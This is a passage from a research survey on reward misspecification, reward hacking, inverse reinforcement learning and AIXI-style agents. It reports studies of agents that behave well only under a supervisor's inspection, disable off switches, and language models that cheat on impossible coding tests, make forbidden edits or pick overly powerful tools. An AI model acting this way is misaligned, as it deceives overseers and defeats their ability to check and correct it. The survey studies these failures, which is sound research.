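Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

P_A does not appear in this equation, so Q-learning learns the policy that would be best if nobody interfered. A related algorithm, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the agent's next action. Virtual Sarsa draws that action from the agent's own policy, so it also ignores interference. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually carried out, so it accounts for future overrides but not for one in the present step. Evolution strategies, which try whole policies and favour those that get the most reward, account for both.

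Langlois and Everitt tested these algorithms on a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. Doing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. Average rewards follow from these rules:

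| Algorithm | Usual choice | Action in simulation | Action attempted in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Do the task | Exploit | 2.7 |

Choosing reality and always doing the task properly would earn 1.8. Evolution strategies earn more by behaving well only under inspection. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer Q-learning, despite its low reward, because its failed attempts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

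Ignoring interference can be a mistake. In two other tests, Q-learning left its off switch alone but drank whisky that made its later movements random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can get both right by treating drunkenness as part of how the world responds and the off switch as an override. The designer decides what counts as the agent's action, a supervisor or the agent's own body may change what the agent can carry out, and the algorithm determines whether the agent learns about the change. The convergence proofs cover agents that store a table of values and keep trying every action in every state, and the neural networks in the traffic study don't meet these conditions.

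### Does a larger action set make things worse?

Giving an agent more actions, as in the traffic example, can increase misalignment only if the agent optimizes a proxy that ranks some policies wrongly. An agent that perfectly optimizes the true reward never does worse with a new action, because it can ignore that action.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this precise. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ such that

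J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In one of their examples, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy gives 1 for each room. Suppose that the robot can at first clean only the kitchen, and then gains two more options:

| Available options | Best option by the proxy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Kitchen | 1 | 3 |
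| Kitchen; attic and bedroom | Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |
| Kitchen; attic and bedroom; all three rooms | All three rooms | 3 | 5.5 |

Adding "attic and bedroom" lowers the true reward, and adding "all three rooms" raises it to the maximum. The reward functions are still hackable after the last addition, because the wrongly ranked pair remains available. Adding options can therefore create opportunities for hacking but never remove them, while the true reward may rise or fall.

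Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally. For a finite set of policies, they prove that an unhackable proxy that fits neither case always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that this second proof requires the policies' visit counts not to all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state. With only two policies, for example, the visit counts always lie on one line, and a proxy can only match the true ranking, reverse it or rank the two policies equally.

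Coarser actions alone do not make the set of policies finite, because an agent can choose between even two actions with infinitely many different probabilities. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting the available policies or the optimization, but stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking.

A designer can set such limits without deleting any action. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward in situations that a trusted reference policy visits, and trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with that assumption. In situations the reference policy never visits, the worst-case reward has no lower limit, which pushes the agent towards familiar behaviour. The method achieved better worst-case rewards than an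 earlier one that penalized departures from the reference policy.

The number of actions considered also matters. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest proxy reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, as this kind of selection gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once. When hacking occurs, the true reward rises to a threshold and then falls.

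### Later experiments with actions and tools

Two experiments from 2025 and 2026 varied action sets in other ways, and neither fits a simple rule that more actions mean more misalignment. *TraversRL* (2026) trains an agent to map pedestrian paths. On familiar data, the overlap score between its paths and the correct ones rose from 0.448 with 181 actions to 0.569 with 721, though the gains were less consistent in other cities. In *HASARD* (2025), a set of safety tasks in Doom, an agent with the game's full action set still kept within its safety limits but earned much less reward than with a simplified set.

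Tools gave language models more opportunities to break rules. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked two older models to transfer money under a limit of $1,000 per transaction. Llama 3.1 broke the rules or tried to in 85% of ambiguous cases when it had a transfer tool, but never gave rule-breaking advice without one. The comparison overstates the change because a model without the tool could not make a forbidden transfer. The other model, Mistral 7B, gave unsafe advice in up to 18% of cases even without tools.

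*The Troy Moment* (2026) compares narrowly defined tools with open-ended ones under the same instruction. A model called Sol considered a forbidden edit in one of seven runs with the narrow tools and five of seven with the open-ended ones. It made the edit in two of the open-ended runs and none of the narrow ones. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that giving a model new actions can also change which actions it considers. But models differ in how they use extra power. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most sometimes chose a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after other tools failed, while three did so less than 10% of the time.

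Restricting an agent's access often reduces exploits. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly or by exploiting shortcuts. Stricter checks and reduced file access together cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success. But exploits became more common when Thaman made the honest work harder and left the same shortcuts available, so the size of the action set is not the only cause.

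*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested both restricting and expanding what models could do. It gave them programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Adding an action that let models stop and flag the task for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

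A safe action helps only if the agent considers it. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told 12 models in simulated environments that they could quit risky tasks. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.17 when the prompt only mentioned quitting and by 0.40 when it also explained when to quit. Helpfulness barely changed. The models could have ended a task without these prompts by giving a final answer, so the prompts mainly drew attention to an action that was already available.

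The reward used in training can matter more than the tools available later. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares two models after reinforcement learning on coding tasks. One model cheated on 52% of one set of impossible tasks when training had rewarded cheating, and on 0.5% after standard training. The other model's rates were 13% and 6.4%. Models that had learned to cheat with tools also cheated on tasks where they had none.

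## Robots that infer what people want from too few possibilities

A designer who cannot write down a good reward can have a robot infer one from human behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot observes what a person does and works out which reward would explain it. Someone has to choose the robot's hypothesis space, the set of possible objectives, before it sees any behaviour. Most methods rely on realizability, meaning that the person's true objective is in that set. Even *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) assumes that the true reward belongs to the learner's class of rewards.

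In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a robot's candidate objectives don't include what the person wants. In their main example, a robot arm carries a cup and a person pushes the arm down to keep the cup near the table. None of the robot's candidate objectives includes distance to the table, so it cannot infer the right one, and an ordinary learner will infer a wrong one instead.

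### A model of imperfect people

Each candidate objective is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a route, such as how close it comes to a laptop. The cost of a route x is C(x) = θ₁Φ₁(x) + θ₂Φ₂(x) + ⋯, where the Φs are the features and the θs are the weights the robot has to infer.

The robot also needs a model of how people act on their objectives. The usual one treats them as noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose low-cost routes but make mistakes:

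P(x | θ, β) = exp(−βC(x)) / Σ exp(−βC(x′)),

where the sum runs over every route x′ the person could have chosen. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably people choose well. If β is 0, all routes are equally likely, and if β is very large, the person almost always takes the cheapest. Standard methods fix β in advance and use Bayes' rule to update only the weights.

A small example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the robot considers two objectives, avoiding the laptop and saving effort, and thinks them equally likely. There are three routes:

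| Route | Cost if the person wants to avoid the laptop | Cost if the person wants to save effort |
|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 3 | 0 |
| Wide around the laptop | 0 | 3 |
| Low, near the table | 2 | 3 |

The person wants the cup near the table and takes the low route. With β fixed at 1, this choice has probability 0.114 under the laptop objective and 0.045 under the effort objective. Neither objective explains the choice well, but Bayesian updating depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so the robot's belief in the laptop objective rises from 50% to 72%. After five identical demonstrations, it reaches 99%. The robot is then almost certain of the wrong objective, just as the cook became sure of the 10% supplier when 80% of the eggs were bad.

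Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer β together with the weights. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If β is 0, the low route has a probability of one third, which is higher than either objective gives it when β is 1. The robot therefore gives β = 0 a probability of 81% after one demonstration and 99.8% after five. It has learned that none of its objectives explains the person's behaviour, and its belief in the laptop objective stays at about 50%.

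Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. When β is low for every objective, the robot can stop and ask the person what they want, or ignore the input and carry on as before. For β to have this meaning, Bobu and colleagues have to fix the overall size of the weights, because otherwise doubling every weight and halving β would give exactly the same predictions.

### Demonstrations with a missing feature

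To test the idea, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. The robot compared 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

| What people were trying to do | Did the robot have this feature? | What the robot inferred |
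|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective with high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear objective, and the lowest values of β |
| The same, standing in a different place | No | From some demonstrations, that they wanted to avoid the laptop, with high β |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear objective from one demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

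The first two results are what the method should produce, and the last two show how it can fail. When people stood in a different place, some routes that avoided their body also avoided the laptop. The laptop objective explained these routes well, so β did not indicate a problem. In the table task, the robot had the right feature but added up the distance to the table at every point along the route. The best route by that measure drops to the table immediately, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked like mistakes.

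### Corrections during a task

Inferring β and the weights together is too slow while somebody is pushing the arm. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how efficient the push is:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on human effort. If the robot knows about the table and the person pushes straight down, u is close to u\* and β̂ is high. If the person is instead turning a tilted cup upright, the push may also lower the cup a little, but a much smaller push would have lowered it just as far, so β̂ is low.

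An ordinary learner changes its weights after every push, in proportion to the change in the features. It would therefore infer that the person who straightened the cup also wanted it lower. Bobu and colleagues multiply the weight change by the probability that the known features explain the push. To relate that probability to β̂, they first recorded corrections from 12 more people whose aims they knew. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017).

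They then ran a user study with 12 participants and four tasks. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair but not in the other. Each participant saw the desired route and corrected the robot, once with β fixed and once with β estimated.

When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001), measured here as the difference between the features of the desired route and those of the robot's route. It also reduced how much the weights moved during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.158), so the extra caution did no detectable harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in whether it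 completed the task as they wanted or understood them. This is to be expected, because ignoring a push only keeps the robot from learning something false, and a robot without the table feature still cannot learn to carry the cup lower.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that their method's biggest limitation is that a robot may lack the right objective but still explain the person's behaviour fairly well, and so mistake misspecification for slight noise. Adding more objectives can make this worse, because one of them is more likely to fit any given push by accident. Universal priors, which cover every computable hypothesis, are the extreme case. A robot with a rich hypothesis space needs many varied demonstrations before it can tell that no single objective explains them all. As the table task showed, the robot also cannot tell from a low β whether its objectives or its model of human behaviour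 is at fault.

### Options the person never considered

The choice model sums over the options the person had, so the robot must also assume what those options were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examine what happens when the robot is wrong about those options. In their example, a shop sells a cheap pack of peanuts in dull packaging and an expensive pack with fewer peanuts in flashy packaging. Buying either pack is a reachable action, but a shopper who notices only the flashy pack considers only that one, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

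Some numbers make the error clear. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the shopper wants good value, which makes the cheap pack worth 2 and the flashy one 0, or attractive packaging, which reverses these rewards. If β is 1, the robot updates as follows:

| Packs the robot thinks the shopper compared | Chance of buying the flashy pack if the shopper wants value | Chance if the shopper wants packaging | Robot's new belief that the shopper wants packaging |
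|---|---|---|---|
| Flashy only | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 12% | 88% | 88% |

The first row is correct because we can't learn someone's taste from a purchase if they saw only one pack. In the second row, three such purchases raise confidence in the false belief to 99.8%. Estimating β would not expose the error, because a desire for attractive packaging explains every purchase perfectly.

Freedman and colleagues sort these errors into five classes, based on how the robot's assumed list of options differs from the person's real list and whether the best option across both lists is on the person's list. They leave out cases where the person chooses an option missing from the robot's list, because the robot can then detect that its list is wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

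| Class | The robot's list, compared with the person's | Which lists include the best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Lacks some options | Both | 0.04 |
| A2 | Has extra options | Both | −0.04 |
| A3 | Lacks some options and has extra ones | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | Has extra options | Only the robot's | 0.228 |
| B3 | Lacks some options and has extra ones | Only the robot's | 2.059 |

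The regret figures come from simulations on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. An agent starts in one corner and has up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner. The robot knows the reward for the goal but has to infer the rewards for touching lava and for each step taken. Freedman and colleagues generated 24 random pairs of lists for each class, six per grid. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on their own list, and the robot inferred the rewards once using that list and once using the wrong list. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong list.

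The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The high mean for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. The robot also tended to be more confident than it would have been with the correct list in A1 and A3, and less confident in A2 and B2.

### When the errors cancel and when they reverse the truth

The figures for A1 and A2 are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Let X and Y be two lists from which the person would make the same choice c. Let R(X, c) be the true reward the robot earns after interpreting c with list X. If the person has X and the robot assumes Y, the regret is R(X, c) − R(Y, c). If the lists are swapped, the regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c), so the two regrets add up to zero. Expected regret is therefore zero when each pair of lists is as likely as the swapped pair.

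In all three A classes, both lists include the best option, so the person makes the same choice from either. Swapping the lists turns an A1 error into an A2 error, but it turns an A3 error into another A3 error, which fits A3's mean regret of almost zero. A wrong list can help by making the robot more confident of the true reward than the evidence justifies. But the theorem shows only that harm and benefit balance on average, and human blind spots need not be symmetrical. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that their random lists are not a realistic model of people.

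B3 is the worst class because it can lead the robot to believe the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person thinks of only two routes, both long and full of lava, and demonstrates the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list contains that route and several better ones, but not the one the person rejected, the person seems to have chosen the worst option available, so the robot infers that they like lava and long routes. In B2, the robot's list would include the rejected route, which limits the error. But if the person considered only one option, there is no rejected option to limit it. This is why the robot in the peanut example ends up believing the opposite of the truth, even though the example is in B2.

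Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic bias on a fifth grid. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the end. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so it assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. After the person demonstrated a long route through lava, the robot's beliefs were badly wrong and too uncertain, and its regret was 0.666.

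Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. That is reasonable if people usually notice their best option. But in both the peanut example and the biased experiment, the robot's list was already too long. Adding options would not have helped, because the robot needed information about which options the person had overlooked.

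### One behaviour, two opposite rewards

To interpret an action, a robot also needs a world model that predicts what the action leads to. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show how much can depend on this model. In their example, an agent can choose to move up, down, left or right on a grid whose edges wrap around, so that an agent leaving one side reappears on the other. With exact movement, the agent moves in the direction it chooses. With slippery movement, choosing "right" moves it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other actions slip in the same way.

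Two rewards can be identical under slippery movement but opposite under exact movement. Here is one such pair:

| Where the agent actually moves | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, choosing "right" earns an average of 1 under reward A and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under reward B. Choosing "left" earns −1 under both, and choosing "up" or "down" earns 0. People with these two rewards would therefore behave identically, and a robot could not tell them apart however many demonstrations it saw. With exact movement, however, going right is best under reward A and going left is best under reward B.

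The same gap causes trouble when the robot's world model is wrong. Suppose a person with reward B keeps choosing "right" on the slippery grid, but the robot believes that movement is exact. The robot then thinks diagonal moves never happen, so the person's choices tell it nothing about the rewards for those moves. It could infer a reward of 1 for moving straight right and −2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. This explains every choice, but on the real grid it gives "right" an average reward of (1 − 2 − 2)/3 = −1, so it favors "left", the opposite of what the person wants. A robot that recorded where each move ended could notice the slipping, but in Skalse and Abate's analysis, the learner sees only which actions the person chooses.

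Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the world model can have this effect. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0 (the rewards rank all policies identically) to 1 (they rank them in opposite order), with unrelated rewards about 0.5 apart. If the robot's transition probabilities differ at all from the true ones, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be within any distance below 0.5 of the true reward. This holds whether the robot models people as perfectly or noisily rational.

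The proof changes the rewards in a way that doesn't affect the average reward under the robot's model. Suppose the robot thinks an action leads to one of two places with equal probability, but the true probabilities are 51% and 49%. Adding 500 to the reward for the first place and subtracting 500 from the reward for the second leaves the average unchanged in the robot's model. With the true probabilities, it raises the average by 0.51 × 500 − 0.49 × 500 = 10, which could outweigh everything else. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a robot that is slightly wrong about how much a person discounts later rewards.

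By contrast, if the robot sees the person's exact policy and the rest of its model is correct, a wrong β changes only the overall scale of the inferred reward, not how it ranks policies. Because β affects the scale, Bobu and colleagues had to fix the size of the weights.

These theorems describe the worst case and do not mean that a robot with a slightly wrong world model will usually infer a terrible reward, since the counterexamples may need rewards as odd as plus and minus 500. A designer could rule out such rewards in advance, but would then have to be sure that the true reward was not among them. In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which bad models of human behaviour led to large errors, but better models reduced them. Skalse and Abate also argue that no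 model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, so it matters how errors in the model affect the inferred reward.

Some errors have limited effects. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people who are slightly mistaken about their objective, or who behave more randomly or less randomly than the robot assumes. If the robot's hypothesis space includes a reward that is close to the true one and explains their behaviour, the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as the one they seem to follow. But more demonstrations cannot remove the remaining bias.

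### Asking about neglected features

In recent work, robots try to find out what demonstrations have failed to teach them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The cup passes a laptop at varying distances, so the robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it.

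Merker and colleagues replace the single β with a separate β for each feature. When a feature's β is close to zero, the demonstrations provide no information about its weight. To find these features, the robot measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which an agent either optimizes or ignores that feature. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then names the neglected feature, says it is uncertain how to handle it, and asks for more demonstrations.

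In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues compared this explanation with two alternatives. The measure was the change in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the robot learned from the new demonstrations:

| What happened before the new demonstrations | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| The robot named the neglected feature | +0.021 |
| The robot showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
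| The robot gave no guidance | −0.018 |

The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant but small. The researchers told participants in advance which four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one, so the study tested the explanation and not the robot's ability to identify the right feature.

The method also assumes that the robot's list already includes the neglected feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) directs people's attention to underspecified features when they compare possible routes. It makes the same assumption, although a language model may supply the list. Neither method would help a robot that had no feature for distance to the table.

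### Adding a feature that was missing

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system called FLEX that can change the list itself. A person watches the robot and types a correction, such as a warning not to spill coffee on the laptop. A language model then edits the features in three steps:

1. If no existing feature covers the correction, it adds one, here distance to the laptop, and writes the code to compute it.
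2. It broadens features that are too narrow, for example from laptops to all electronic devices.
3. It removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations as usual. The person's words supply new features, and the demonstrations show how much each feature matters.

The third step addresses the opposite problem, a list with too many features, which can lead a robot to attach importance to coincidences. *Masked IRL* (2025), which addresses only this problem, uses a language model to mark which parts of the robot's state description are relevant to an instruction, and penalizes the reward model during training for depending on the others.

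In seven grid scenarios that required different combinations of the three edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00, and a language model that rewrote the whole list in one step scored between 0.64 and 0.99. In longer sequences of corrections on a simulated robot arm, the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features, while FLEX maintained its performance. In a user study, 12 participants rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than the method that only added features (p = 0.006). They watched the robot in simulation because some of the other methods produced erratic arm movements.

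FLEX still depends on a person to notice that something is wrong and put it into words. Estimating β could help by letting the robot ask the person when its confidence is low, and Bobu and colleagues suggested switching to a richer hypothesis space in that case. How broadly FLEX applies a correction depends on the language model's estimate of what people usually want. This works for common preferences, such as keeping liquids away from electronics, but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. FLEX also ignores information about how much a feature matters. If someone tells the robot to stay even further from the laptop, it does not give more weight to that distance, and has to learn the weight from demonstrations.

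## A universal hypothesis space, and spaces that grow

FLEX can add a missing feature to a robot's list, but only after a person notices that something is wrong. Two theoretical approaches are meant to work without that person. One starts from a hypothesis space that contains every computable world, and the other starts from a small space and gives rules for enlarging it.

### Every computable world at once

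In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over everything a computer could print. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and feed it coin flips as its program. A given program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability that the output begins with a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over the programs p that print x, each counted only up to the point where x is complete. Every computable pattern gets some probability, and a program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. The cook who considered only suppliers with 1% and 10% bad eggs could never learn that 80% were bad. Solomonoff's prior includes the 80% supplier from the start, because a short program can simulate one.

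AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions and rewards. At each step t it sends an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, made up of an observation and a reward rₜ. A hypothesis is now a program q that reads the actions and prints the percepts. The weight of a series of percepts, given a series of actions, is

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−length of q),

where the sum runs over the programs that answer those actions with those percepts. AIXI then chooses

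aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) ⋯ max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + ⋯ + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

The symbol in brackets after each maximum or sum is what it ranges over, and m is the last step whose reward the agent counts. The formula is easiest to read from the right. For every history that could lead up to step m, AIXI finds the action with the highest expected reward. It then finds the best action at step m − 1, given that it will act that way at step m, and works back to the present.

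AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. Its designer would also have to choose a machine and a channel for actions, and its hypotheses are limited to computable worlds, even though it seems to remove the need to choose a hypothesis space.

### The choice of machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, but this hardly matters for prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs after a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes the limit on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no similar guarantee holds for AIXI. For any computable policy π, some universal machine makes AIXI follow π as long as the reward it expects from doing so is not close to zero.

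Their construction, the dogmatic prior, works as follows, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ, as defined above.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
3. Choose a small positive number ε and form the new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. It is still universal, because every environment in ξ keeps some weight.
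4. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule never moves weight between them. The share of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) and that of ξ at ε/(1 + ε).
5. Any departure from π is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), even if ξ promises the maximum reward for it. Whenever ξ expects more than ε from following π, following π is the only optimal action.

If ε is 0.05, AIXI is about 95% sure that disobedience leads to hell, and no other action can be worth more than 0.048 to it. If π is "always pull the left lever" and AIXI expects that lever to pay 10% of the time, AIXI will keep pulling it even if the lever next to it always pays.

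Realizability holds in this example, yet AIXI never learns about the better lever because it never pulls it. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but it learns nothing from this about the policies it avoids. In a task that rewards correct guesses about the next bit of a sequence, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a revised construction that pairs each environment in the mixture with its own version of hell.

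Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. The prior's machine uses the first m bits of every program as a random code to scramble the agent's actions. All codes are equally likely, so the percepts don't depend on what the agent does and every policy is optimal.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that the machine and some standard machine each need only a short program to imitate the other, but a dogmatic machine can pass this test if its dogma is simple. With ε at 0.05, the dogmatic machine needs only 5 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, and the standard machine needs only enough bits to describe π and ε. The test also assumes that a standard machine has already been chosen.

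Extra exploration is a better remedy. An agent called BayesExp explores enough that its average performance approaches the optimum, whichever machine is chosen. This requires taking actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, where the best remaining policy may be easy to find.

### The channel for actions

AIXI's hypotheses describe which percepts follow which actions, but not how those actions are chosen, because the formula assumes that AIXI will pick the best one at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is running their mind. The designer has thus fixed the boundary between the agent and its environment, which Cartesian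 frames leave open to choice.

Critics conclude that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction. *The Problem with AIXI* lists "immortalism" among the signs of this fault. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that this is only partly right. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities that a hypothesis gives to the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

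L = 1 − Σ P(e | history and action),

where the sum runs over the possible next percepts e. AIXI can therefore expect that jumping off a cliff will end its percepts, and can avoid the cliff for that reason.

Martin and colleagues prove that this way of representing death is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if all rewards are positive and seeks it if they are all negative. Adding the same constant to every reward normally makes no difference to an optimizer, but here it can make an agent seek death instead of avoiding it.

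AIXI also lowers its estimate of the risk of death as it survives, even when the real risk stays the same. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two environments that are identical except that one has a 10% risk of death at each step. After it survives 20 steps, the probability of the risky one has fallen to 0.9²⁰ / (1 + 0.9²⁰), or about 11%. Only observing its own death could raise that probability, and the agent can't observe that. Martin and colleagues prove that when the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the real risk. It may still believe that actions it hasn't tried, such as jumping off a cliff, are fatal.

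AIXI can therefore represent the end of its percepts but not damage to its reasoning. Its formula doesn't allow for an accident that alters the computation so that AIXI's next action is no longer the best one. The Q-learning agent made a similar mistake when it drank the whisky.

### A world that contains the agent

AIXI's hypothesis space contains only environments that a computer could simulate, at least approximately. No program can compute what AIXI does, so a world with a second AIXI in it is outside that space.

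Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that the problem is more general. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a fully detailed model of the world, which would have to include the agent and the model itself. The true world is therefore missing from its hypotheses, and realizability fails for any such agent, however fast its computer.

If a Bayesian gives a hypothesis a prior weight w, its total log loss can never exceed that hypothesis's by more than log₂(1/w) bits, whether or not any of the hypotheses is true. For a weight of 1/8, the limit is 3 bits, however long the sequence. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability, probabilities may oscillate forever, confidence may not match accuracy, and estimates of hidden causes may be bad. They also note that the known results about how well AIXI acts, as opposed to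 how well it predicts, all assume realizability.

They accept that an agent might know the true laws and initial state of its world but be unable to work out the consequences. The world is then in the agent's hypothesis space in one sense, but that doesn't help a Bayesian agent, which needs to know what each hypothesis predicts in order to use Bayes' rule.

### Agents that can predict one another

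Game theorists met this problem when they studied players who learn about each other. Suppose each player has a prior over the other's strategies and plays the best response to it. The players can learn only if each prior gives positive probability to what the other really does, a condition known as a grain of truth. But if both consider all computable strategies, their best responses may be uncomputable and so fall outside the set. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the problem of finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. For two decades, most results were proofs that particular approaches could not work.

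The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will print 0 or 1 and then print the opposite, which would make any definite answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random, so the program prints each digit half the time.

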